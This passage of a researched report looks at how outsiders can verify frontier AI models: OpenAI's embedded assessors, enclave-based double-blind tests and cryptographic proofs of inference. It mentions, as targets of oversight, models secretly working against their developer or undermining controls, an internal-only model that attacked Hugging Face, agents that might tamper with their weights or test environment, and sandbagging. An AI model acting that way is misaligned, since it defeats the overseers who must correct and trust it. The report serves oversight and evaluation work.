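On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Each company agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law. If each company hires and pays its own auditor, the auditor will depend on the company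 for income. The accord does make breaking these promises more embarrassing, because the companies made them publicly and to a president who can affect their business in other ways.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, the day of California's suit, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with the company. OpenAI presented the agreements partly as a way to meet its commitments under the accord.

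| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
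| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults | Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors will see more than most outsiders have before. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and examine saved versions of the model from different stages. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to undermine their controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo already knows some of OpenAI's methods from earlier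 joint research, which should save time but also makes it less of an outsider.

The agreements still fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also contrasts the restrictions with what Altman had offered. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That check matters to a relying party because a framework is only useful if the company applies it.

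OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Developers also reasonably fear that evaluators who move between companies could take trade secrets with them. This justifies background checks and a waiting period before an evaluator works for a rival. It is a weaker reason to restrict which OpenAI employees an evaluator may speak to, since the evaluator has already signed a confidentiality agreement.

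#### Who pays

Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing and supplies the devices and workspace. Similarly, METR accepts access to models and free use of them for its risk assessments, but no payment, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Both organisations still depend on the developer for something they cannot buy elsewhere, so refusing payment reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it.

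Goodfire is harder to count as an independent evaluator because it will help OpenAI's researchers find faults in their models and improve them. Thezvi compares this to contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may be very useful for safety, but a customer or regulator should treat it as help for the developer and look elsewhere for an independent evaluation.

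#### Who may publish

Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes the fact independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

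Transluce has editorial control over its report, with similar limits on confidential information. It can also disclose what access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it. An unredacted version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety at the company. These terms are clearly better than those of the summer pilot, because readers will at least know where information is missing. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models covers the kind of system that attacked Hugging Face. Transluce would report any bad behavior by such a model to the committee but could not publish it.

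#### Who controls access

OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who enter its offices and decides on their requests for more access. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. If Transluce disagrees with a decision, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but not to anyone outside the company and its foundation.

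OpenAI also controls which employees Apollo can interview, though the assessors can ask to add people to the approved list. If an employee who is not on the list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR. This route is nearly useless to an employee who wants to report a problem in confidence, because the company would learn who had come forward.

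A dispute at OpenAI in October makes this restriction more worrying. The company had dismissed three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI alleged a breach of trust, while the researchers argued that the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The three published a letter about the allegations, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

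Transluce does not explain in its announcement who could end the pilot early or for what reasons. In practice, OpenAI could stop the work by closing an account or withdrawing a pass, because the assessors use its devices on its premises. Transluce could then tell the public that it had lost access, but it could not finish the assessment. Transluce also hopes to return for a longer assessment in early 2027, and the two sides have not settled the details, so it has some reason to avoid offending OpenAI. A stronger agreement would guarantee access for a fixed period, list the few reasons for ending it early, such as a security breach by the assessor, and require both sides to announce an early end publicly.

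## Using attested hardware to guarantee a test result

The assessors embedded at OpenAI work on its premises, with its devices and its permission, so outsiders have to trust both the assessors and the company. Attested hardware reduces the need for trust in one part of an evaluation, running the test. The developer loads its weights into a secure enclave, the evaluator loads its questions, and the hardware produces a signed statement that lets both check that nobody altered the test. This arrangement would solve the confidentiality problem for any test that fits inside an enclave.

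Researchers tried this in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Only the 2026 trial used a company's secret model and an evaluator's secret questions.

### How an enclave works

A cloud company that rents a computer to a customer could read the customer's data, or it could run a different program from the one requested and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) calls these the problems of privacy and veracity. Enclaves address both problems. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI, has its own enclave technology.

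The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and signs messages with it. Others can check a signature with the matching public key but cannot forge one. The manufacturer publishes certificates for these public keys, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign its certificates, a signature no longer proves that it came from a genuine chip.

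Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk, so an employee of the cloud company who copied the memory or took the disk would get only encrypted data. But the enclave has to decrypt the data to work on it, as Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* explains, so secrecy also depends on the barrier around the enclave.

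Encryption does not help if the software inside the enclave leaks the data. For example, if the software allows remote login, an administrator could change the program after the customer has checked it. Engineers therefore remove remote login, keyboard and screen access from the operating system, and limit what the applications can send out. Customers then need to know that the enclave is running only this restricted software.

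As the enclave starts, each layer of software measures the next by computing its hash, or digital fingerprint, before handing over control. The chain runs from the firmware through the operating system to the evaluation program, and any change to a layer changes its fingerprint. The chip puts the fingerprints into an attestation report and signs it. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. Customers encrypt what they send with that key, so only the enclave described in the report can read it.

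A fingerprint identifies a piece of software but does not show what it does. To find out, someone has to read the source code, build the software from it and check that the resulting file has the same fingerprint. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source code always produces the same file. Customers can leave this work to an auditor they trust. If the operator has substituted different software, one honest person can expose it by rebuilding the original and publishing the mismatch.

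Each party verifies the report for itself and sends its data only if every check passes. It traces the signature back to the manufacturer's certificate and compares every fingerprint with the expected value. It also checks that the report contains a random number the party sent to the enclave, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new.

Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the chip's lowest-level code, because it is closed source. Customers can refuse versions that are too old, but otherwise they have to trust the manufacturer. Trask and colleagues point out that every user of the hardware gets the same code, so a cloud company cannot secretly alter it for one victim. But a flaw in that code would affect all users at once.

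*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) explains that attestation shows that the intended software is running, but not that this software is free of vulnerabilities or backdoors. An evaluator could check every fingerprint correctly and still send its questions to a vulnerable program.

### A double-blind evaluation from agreement to result

An ordinary enclave protects one customer from the cloud company, but a double-blind evaluation must also protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues start with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could agree on a short program that takes both balances, names the richer person and deletes everything. One of them starts an enclave with this program, both check the attestation, and both upload their balances. This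 works because each can read the whole program before uploading anything.

The code used in an AI evaluation may itself contain secrets, since the developer's code for running the model reveals part of the model's design and the evaluator's scoring code may reveal the evaluator's methods. But secret code consists largely of public operations, such as adding tables of numbers, and most of these operations cannot send data anywhere. Each side can hide parts of its code if the enclave's software confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. Each side then has good reason to believe that the other's hidden code cannot leak its data, even without knowing what that code does.

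The full procedure uses PySyft, open-source software from OpenMined, the nonprofit that also works with the US testing centre. It has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, the evaluator prepares its questions and scoring code, and they agree to work together.
2. One party starts and pays for the enclave, perhaps at a cloud company. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
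3. Both parties request the signed fingerprints of the enclave's software and check them.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each party can supply a fake model or fake questions for the other to practise on.
5. Each party uploads its real code and its secret material to the enclave.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, with the hidden parts blacked out, and approves or rejects it.
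7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand.

The hardware does not make a developer accept a test, because either party can withhold approval and the host can stop the work by switching off the enclave. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) notes that model owners could veto any research question in OpenMined's deployments up to then, and suggests that legislation could require companies to accept important research anyway. The parties also decide who receives the result, so an evaluator that wants to publish it needs the right to do so in its agreement with the developer.

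### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined first tried the method on an AI evaluation with Anthropic and the UK institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of its own models, and the UK institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of secret questions. The test ran on an H100 in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

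The pilot tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation and run it together. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. People spent nearly all the rest preparing and approving the work. Neither side had anything to lose, so the pilot could not show that companies would trust an enclave with real secrets.

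Beers and Toner give a less precise figure of "under two hours" for running the evaluation. Neither figure is a good guide to how long a realistic test would take, because five questions for a tiny model need very little computing or review.

The pilot hid the weights and the questions, but the evaluator could see the model's architecture and Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code. NVIDIA and Microsoft ran the services that checked the attestation. Participants found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something simpler, like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection. A padlock would save time, but anyone relying on it would still need to know who had decided to show it.

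### The 2025 prototype and its costs

The pilot left open how to show that customers later use the same model that the auditor tested, and a prototype from the University of Cambridge dealt with this problem. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into preparation, audit and use.

In an optional preparation step, the enclave compresses the model by storing its weights less precisely (quantisation) and signs a statement linking the compressed model's fingerprint to the original's. In the audit, the developer and the auditor upload their encrypted material, and the enclave runs the test. It then signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the model and the test to the result, and publishes the statement in a public log.

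To serve customers later, the developer loads the model into another enclave. This enclave compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the log and shuts down if they differ. Each answer carries a signature that links it to the audited model. A customer who gets a harmful answer could show the signed exchange to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

Schnabl and colleagues built the prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which ran on ordinary processors without a graphics processor. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with public weights, to four bits per weight and gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and responses to toxic messages. For comparison, they ran the same tests without an enclave on ordinary processors and on a graphics processor.

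| Setup | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, graphics processor | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The paper's introduction and conclusion put the cost of the enclave at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but its own prices give a much higher figure:

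- Ordinary processor against graphics processor: $2.61 ÷ $0.12 ≈ 21.7
- Enclave against ordinary processor: $5.80 ÷ $2.61 ≈ 2.2
- Enclave against graphics processor: $5.80 ÷ $0.12 ≈ 48

The 21.7-fold figure therefore leaves out the cost of the enclave. With the same number of cores, the enclave made the model only about 10% slower, but it needed a larger machine that cost twice as much per hour. Together these multiply the figure by 2.2, giving a full penalty of about 48-fold, most of which comes from the lack of a graphics processor.

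At these rates, a million-token test would cost $58 and take more than six days in the enclave, compared with $1.20 and less than an hour and a half on the graphics processor. The price would hardly matter to a government or a large company, but the delay would. A short benchmark could still fit into the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend for outside evaluators, but a test in which an agent writes millions of tokens while working through a simulated network would probably take too long.

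Graphics processors with enclaves should be far cheaper, though estimates of the remaining overhead differ widely. Schnabl and colleagues expect it to fall to as little as five times, while Trask and colleagues put it below 5% for the 2026 trial. If both are measured against the plain graphics processor's $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, the first estimate means about $0.60 and the second less than $0.13.

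The five-fold figure is a forecast, and the 5% figure comes from a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which sells the chip, so neither was measured in these trials. NVIDIA may well be right about some kinds of work, but an evaluator should time a small sample of its own test before setting a budget.

Compression creates a separate problem. The compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the graphics processor. The enclave probably did not cause the gap, since the compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6% on ordinary processors without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to lower precision and a different limit on how much text the model could take in.

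They regard an audit of the compressed model as a valid approximation of an audit of the full one. But the signature shows only that the compressed model came from the full one, not that the two behave alike. If the compressed model scores lower on a test for dangerous abilities, the full model could look safer than it is.

### The 2026 test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had tested one of its proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without seeing the weights or revealing their questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) names the evaluators as Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

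AVERI went first, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. It used reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's institute brought its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

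The AILuminate test ran on one H100 and an Intel processor in Google's cloud. Google sent the weights into the enclave, and AVERI encrypted its prompts before they went in. AVERI then decrypted the model's answers, and its staff judged them.

The paper by Trask and colleagues shows that the organisations were willing to put real secrets into an enclave, which the 2024 pilot had not shown. It reports no scores, number of prompts, running time or cost, so it provides no evidence about how safe Gemini is. The account also comes from the participants, and half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation.

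Google risked less by testing this model than it would with its newest one. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates a preview of the tested model to 14 months before the announcement. Google and OpenMined both call it "frontier class", which is generous for an older, lightweight model. Developers may be much more reluctant to upload weights that a competitor would pay a great deal to steal.

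Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were now a greater obstacle than computing. Without a figure for this work, nobody can say whether the method was faster than ordinary outside testing. A second evaluation between the same organisations should be faster, because they can reuse their agreements and much of the reviewed code.

A shared platform could spread the cost of setting up such tests over many users. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one that already exists in medicine. It evaluates medical AI models on patient data while hiding both the data and the models' code. Hospitals and developers can use it without designing a new arrangement for every test.

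### What the signature covers

A signed result can establish that a particular test ran on a particular model and produced a particular output, but not that the test was any good. The hardware would have signed GPT-4 Turbo's misleading 5% score on the early hacking benchmark, and it cannot prevent sandbagging.

Secrecy can also make faults harder to repair. In the 2026 trial, Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, so it would need some examples from the evaluators to fix a specific fault or dispute a grade. An evaluator could release a few questions and stop using them in later tests.

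The signature may also not cover the final score. AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves, so the hardware could authenticate the answers but not the grades. The Cambridge prototype computed its result inside the enclave, which works well for multiple-choice questions but less well for dangerous advice, where an expert may have to decide whether the instructions would work. A second expert could check a sample of the grades.

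The fingerprint identifies a file but does not show that the file is the model the developer sells. Beers and Toner listed protection against swapping the audited model for another as a feature OpenMined might add in the future. The 2026 procedure ended when the enclave released the result, and no later step showed that the tested weights were the ones Google's customers use.

The Cambridge design makes this connection by requiring the developer to serve customers from an enclave as well. Companies have begun to run AI services in enclaves to protect privacy. Google Cloud (2026) announced that it had built a platform with Apple for running Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google's machines. Meta designed WhatsApp's Private Inference so that enclaves process users' messages and Meta cannot read them. A developer could extend such a system to check the model it serves against the audited model's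 fingerprint. The check would also have to cover the system prompt, safety filters and tools.

After the July 2026 incidents, an evaluator might also hope that an enclave would contain a dangerous agent. Trask and colleagues speculate that the machine would stop at once if a model tampered with its weights or test environment, because the fingerprints would no longer match. But the basic mechanism measures software as it loads, so catching later changes would require continuous monitoring. Their own example of remote login shows that someone can change a program after the enclave has signed its fingerprint. Cutting off outbound connections would be a simpler precaution, but any tools or simulated networks the agent needs would then have to be inside the enclave.

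### Chip makers, side channels and software faults

Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company could defeat an enclave only by colluding with the chip maker. That is a reasonable basis for trust between businesses, since a chip maker caught helping one customer spy on another would lose many other customers. It is weaker protection against a government that could pressure both companies. The Cambridge prototype did not have this separation, because Amazon supplied the enclave technology and ran the cloud.

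Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that people relying on the result can choose which signature to trust. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, because each enclave holds a copy of the weights and the questions, and an attacker needs to break into only one enclave to get them. The approach works well for a public model and benchmark, but it is a poor choice when the weights are worth billions.

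Attackers can also get secrets out of a chip without help from its maker. In a side-channel attack, they infer the data from indirect signs such as power use or timing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites Intel's older SGX enclaves as a warning, since researchers repeatedly broke them through side channels and by deliberately causing faults. Researchers have also attacked newer enclaves that protect whole virtual machines.

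When researchers find such a flaw, the manufacturer can often fix it with new firmware, and the parties can refuse to use machines that still run the old version. If the flaw is in cryptography built into the chip, the owner may have to replace the hardware. Neither fix can undo a past leak, but the evaluator can repeat a test whose result is in doubt. Recording the firmware version used in each test would help the evaluator identify which results a newly discovered flaw affects.

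In April 2026, Ansari rated enclaves on AI chips as still needing research and development before regulators can rely on them, a category he reserves for ideas without working prototypes. Google's trial has since provided a prototype for a small model. His caution still makes sense against a hostile state with physical access to the machines.

Ordinary software mistakes can be just as damaging. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a pre-launch audit that found several vulnerabilities in Meta's system. These undermined its promise of privacy, and Meta patched them. The auditors warn that attackers can exploit any input the enclave does not measure and any check the programmers leave out. An evaluator with valuable questions should therefore have an independent security team examine the whole setup before the first upload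 and again after major changes.

### The limit of one graphics processor

The largest AI models do not fit on one graphics processor, and the enclaves in these trials did not extend across several. Ansari reports that the graphics-processor enclaves available in April 2026 had the same limit, though NVIDIA had indicated that a later generation would not. He considers the April 2026 enclaves suitable for limited checks on a single processor.

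The H100 in Google's trial had 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone, or at least 13 H100s. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model would still need seven, and the evaluator would then be testing an altered model. Trask and colleagues expect to need clusters of connected enclaves for future evaluations, because the most advanced models are growing beyond trillions of parameters.

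Connecting the processors creates new risks. Even if they encrypt all their messages, the timing of those messages could reveal something about the model's design. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues identified this as an unsolved problem after the 2024 pilot.

Until larger enclaves are ready, developers can offer evaluators a smaller model from the same family. Testing the smaller model is useful if customers will use it, but does not reliably rule out a dangerous ability in the larger one, which is likely to be more capable and is usually the model governments most want to test.

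### Google as developer, host and verifier

Trask and colleagues propose a stricter procedure than the one they carried out. In their design, the evaluator can inspect the developer's code or confirm that the hidden parts use only approved operations. Gemini's software contained proprietary components that Google would have had to replace with public ones. The team judged this too much work for the pilot, and AVERI knowingly accepted the less strict procedure.

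This gap matters because the proprietary code handled AVERI's questions in readable form inside the enclave. A hidden instruction in that code could in principle have tried to leak them. The surrounding software may have blocked such attempts, and nothing suggests that Google made one. But the evaluators' confidence depended on Google's honesty as well as the hardware.

The operating system had a smaller weakness. Google publishes its source code and expected fingerprints, and an outside party has validated its build process, but outsiders cannot rebuild an identical copy because the process uses Google's private signing keys. They have to trust that the published source code matches the software that ran.

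Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. The company was therefore developer, cloud host and verifier in the same test.

| Google's role | What a dishonest company might do | How an evaluator could rely on it less |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Hide code that copies the questions | Allow only approved operations, or have a trusted third party read the code |
| Cloud host | Stop the test or attack the machine physically | Rent the enclave from a company with no stake in the result |
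| Attestation verifier | Approve software that differs from what the parties agreed | Check the chip makers' signatures directly or use an independent service |

Intel and NVIDIA made the chips, so Google did not control everything. But a cloud company that also owns the model under test has a motive to look at the questions, which weakens the argument that it is unlikely to collude with a chip maker. Moving the test to a competitor's cloud would reduce this conflict of interest. The enclave should make the move more acceptable to the developer, since the competitor would have no ordinary way to read the weights.

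Isaac and colleagues state without qualification that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical paper supports the narrower claim that Google could not have read the prompts through its usual systems, but the evaluators had no complete, independent way to rule out deliberate cheating.

That is still much better than sending questions through an ordinary interface, because benchmark questions often get into training data by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. The pilot kept the prompts out of the logs and datasets where these leaks begin. An evaluator that suspects a developer of deliberate cheating would need the stricter procedure, with inspected code and a verifier that the developer does not control.

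## Other guarantees: mathematical proofs, insurance and bonds

Anyone who relies on attested hardware must trust the chip's manufacturer. A mathematical proof avoids this because others can check it with ordinary software on their own computers. Researchers are developing zero-knowledge proofs of evaluation, which show that a particular model produced a particular score, and safety proofs, which are meant to show that a system will stay within set limits when people use it. Insurance, bonds and warranties provide financial guarantees instead.

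### Proving a score without revealing the weights

Suppose a developer reports that its secret model answered 80% of a public benchmark correctly. Outsiders cannot repeat the test without the model, and the developer might have invented the number or tested a better model than the one it sells. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, describe how a developer could prove the result with zkSNARKs, a type of short zero-knowledge proof. The procedure has four steps:

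1. The developer converts the model into a circuit, a list of equations that covers every operation in the model. Software then generates a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else.
2. The developer runs the model on the benchmark in the ordinary way and saves each question x and answer y.
3. For each pair, the developer computes a proof π from the proving key, the weights W, the question and the answer. The proof includes a fingerprint of the weights, H(W). The developer publishes the proofs together, and anyone can check them and work out the score.
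4. Later, a customer who doubts one of the model's answers can ask the developer to prove that a model with the same fingerprint produces it.

The last step shows that the developer has the tested model and that this model gives the disputed answer. It does not show that the developer used that model at the time, but a developer that serves a different model will probably be asked eventually about an answer it cannot prove came from the tested one.

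In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain three techniques that let a checker catch a false answer without repeating the whole calculation. With a commitment, the developer reduces the weights and intermediate results to a short fingerprint, and cannot change them afterwards without detection. The sumcheck protocol handles the multiplication of large tables of numbers, which makes up most of a language model's computation. Each number in the resulting table is a long sum. In every round, the checker sends a random number and the developer must reply with a simple formula that fits its earlier replies. Each round halves the number of remaining terms, so a sum of about a million terms (2²⁰) takes 20 rounds, and the checker will almost certainly detect a false total. For operations that are awkward to write as sums, the developer uses a lookup argument, which proves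 that every input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

These proofs protect the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's. The weights never leave the developer's machines, although South and colleagues' method reveals the model's general architecture. But the developer has to run the test, so it sees every question. An evaluator that wants to keep its questions secret still needs an enclave or a trusted intermediary.

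How much the public learns depends on what the developer reveals with the proofs. If the developer publishes all of the model's answers, outsiders can look for faults the benchmark's designers did not consider, such as a face-recognition model that works much less well for some groups of people. Competitors could also use the answers to train a copy of the model. The developer can prevent this by adding a proof that reveals only the final score, but then nobody else can examine the answers.

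A valid proof can still be misleading. South and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train a model to do well on the chosen benchmark and then truthfully prove its score. The developer could also run twenty benchmarks and publish only the three most flattering results. A relying party can prevent this selective reporting by requiring the developer to publish the model's fingerprint and the list of benchmarks before testing begins.

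### How large a model can a developer prove?

The largest language model that South and colleagues tested had 250,000 parameters, far fewer than any commercial chatbot. Proving a single token of its output took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, though checking the proof took less than three seconds. At that rate, proving the results of a benchmark of 1,000 questions with one-token answers would have taken one machine 32 days.

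In September 2026, *Beyond Training* found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and judged them orders of magnitude too expensive for commercial use with the most advanced models. Two much faster systems appeared in November. Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released FlashProve (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026), and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system from the company MoonMath.ai. The table compares both systems with the 2024 work of South and colleagues and with zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024).

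| System | Largest model proved | Text covered | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 1 output token | 46 minutes | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 13 minutes | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active per token | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average, in batches | Yes |

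The times are only roughly comparable, because the systems ran on different computers and prove slightly different things, but the improvement is very large. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor. A benchmark of 1,000 questions, each filling the 1,024-token limit, would therefore take about 2.6 hours, after a one-off preparation of 39 minutes. The proofs would take up about 19 gigabytes, and checking them on a single processor thread would take just under six hours.

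FlashProve still needs 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as ordinary software running the same model. A developer could easily afford this for a short benchmark, but not for every reply to every customer. The developer could instead prove a random sample of replies, or only those that customers challenge.

Long tests are a bigger problem than cost. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, while an agent trying to break into a simulated network may read and write millions. Sable has proved sequences of 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds each. Both limits are probably temporary, but a longer proof would still cover only the model's calculations. Someone would have to vouch separately for the tools and the simulated network.

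The proofs also apply to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which can change what the model writes. Both systems use this version because ordinary AI software rounds numbers in ways that can vary from run to run, and a proof cannot allow for that variation. According to Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, researchers compared 192 replies from an ordinary version of the model with FlashProve's version, and no reply matched the FlashProve version's preferred token at every position. Solberg found that Sable's version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. If a developer proves a score for the whole-number version but sells the ordinary one, the tested model differs from the one sold, as with the compressed model in the Cambridge enclave prototype.

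Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, which restricts who can use it. Each proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights. That doesn't matter for an open-weight model. A customer may want to check that a hosting company is running the full version of such a model and not a cheaper substitute, and at about 6 cents for 4,096 tokens, an occasional check would be affordable.

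Some researchers accept weaker evidence in return for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to a record of the whole calculation and then reveals only a few paths through it. Committing to the record took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same model's work. A developer who cheated could pass one check but would be unlikely to pass hundreds.

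### Proving that a system will behave safely

A benchmark score, even with a proof, only describes answers that a model has already given. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out a family of approaches that would provide guarantees about future behaviour. Each approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's surroundings respond to what it does;
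- a safety specification, which states the property that the system must satisfy;
- a verifier, which checks the system against the specification within the world model and produces a guarantee, either a strict proof or a weaker numerical assurance.

Suppose an AI system controls the heater of a chemical tank that must not exceed 90°C. The world model assumes that the heater adds at most 3 degrees a minute, that the tank loses at least 2 degrees a minute when the heater is off, and that outside conditions add at most 2 degrees a minute. A rule lets the system turn the heater on, for one minute at a time, only when the tank is at 85°C or below. With the heater on, the tank can then reach at most 85 + 3 + 2 = 90°C. With the heater off, a tank at 90°C can reach at most 90 − 2 + 2 = 90°C. A tank that starts within the limit will therefore stay within it, whatever the AI system does under the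 rule.

But if a fire next door adds 4 degrees a minute, the tank will overheat even though the proof contains no mistake. The main objection to safety proofs is that, outside simple settings, nobody can describe the real world well enough. A chatbot that answers chemistry questions affects the world through its readers, so its world model would have to predict what they do next. "Causes no serious harm" is also very hard to specify mathematically. Yu (2026) adds in *Towards Safe World Models* that even a model that predicts accurately may not be safe to rely on, because errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions.

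Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model can be incomplete as long as it has enough detail for the specification and the setting, and that it should overestimate uncertain effects. In the tank example, a cautious engineer could assume that outside conditions warm the tank by as much as 4 degrees a minute. No rule for the heater would then pass, because the tank could warm up even with the heater off, and the engineer would know to install stronger cooling. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond* (2026) adds some further support by citing research in which AI systems learned world models with measurable error. A verifier could allow for that error with a safety margin.

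This reply works well for narrow systems with known physical limits. It is much less convincing for general-purpose models, because researchers can measure error only in the situations they have examined, and a capable model may find others. Cautious assumptions can also make a system less useful. If the world model allows for everything a reader might do with a chemistry answer, the verifier will reject nearly every useful answer.

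A relying party should therefore read the assumptions before the proof. Publishing both would make a safety proof unusually transparent, since an outsider could identify exactly which assumption is wrong. Efficiency depends on how often the system changes. A proof for a simple heater rule may remain valid for years, but a new model, tool or setting can require new work. A proof does not protect the weights, but a verifier that examines only the rule limiting the AI system, as in the tank example, does not need access to them.

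### How a premium can reward safer practice

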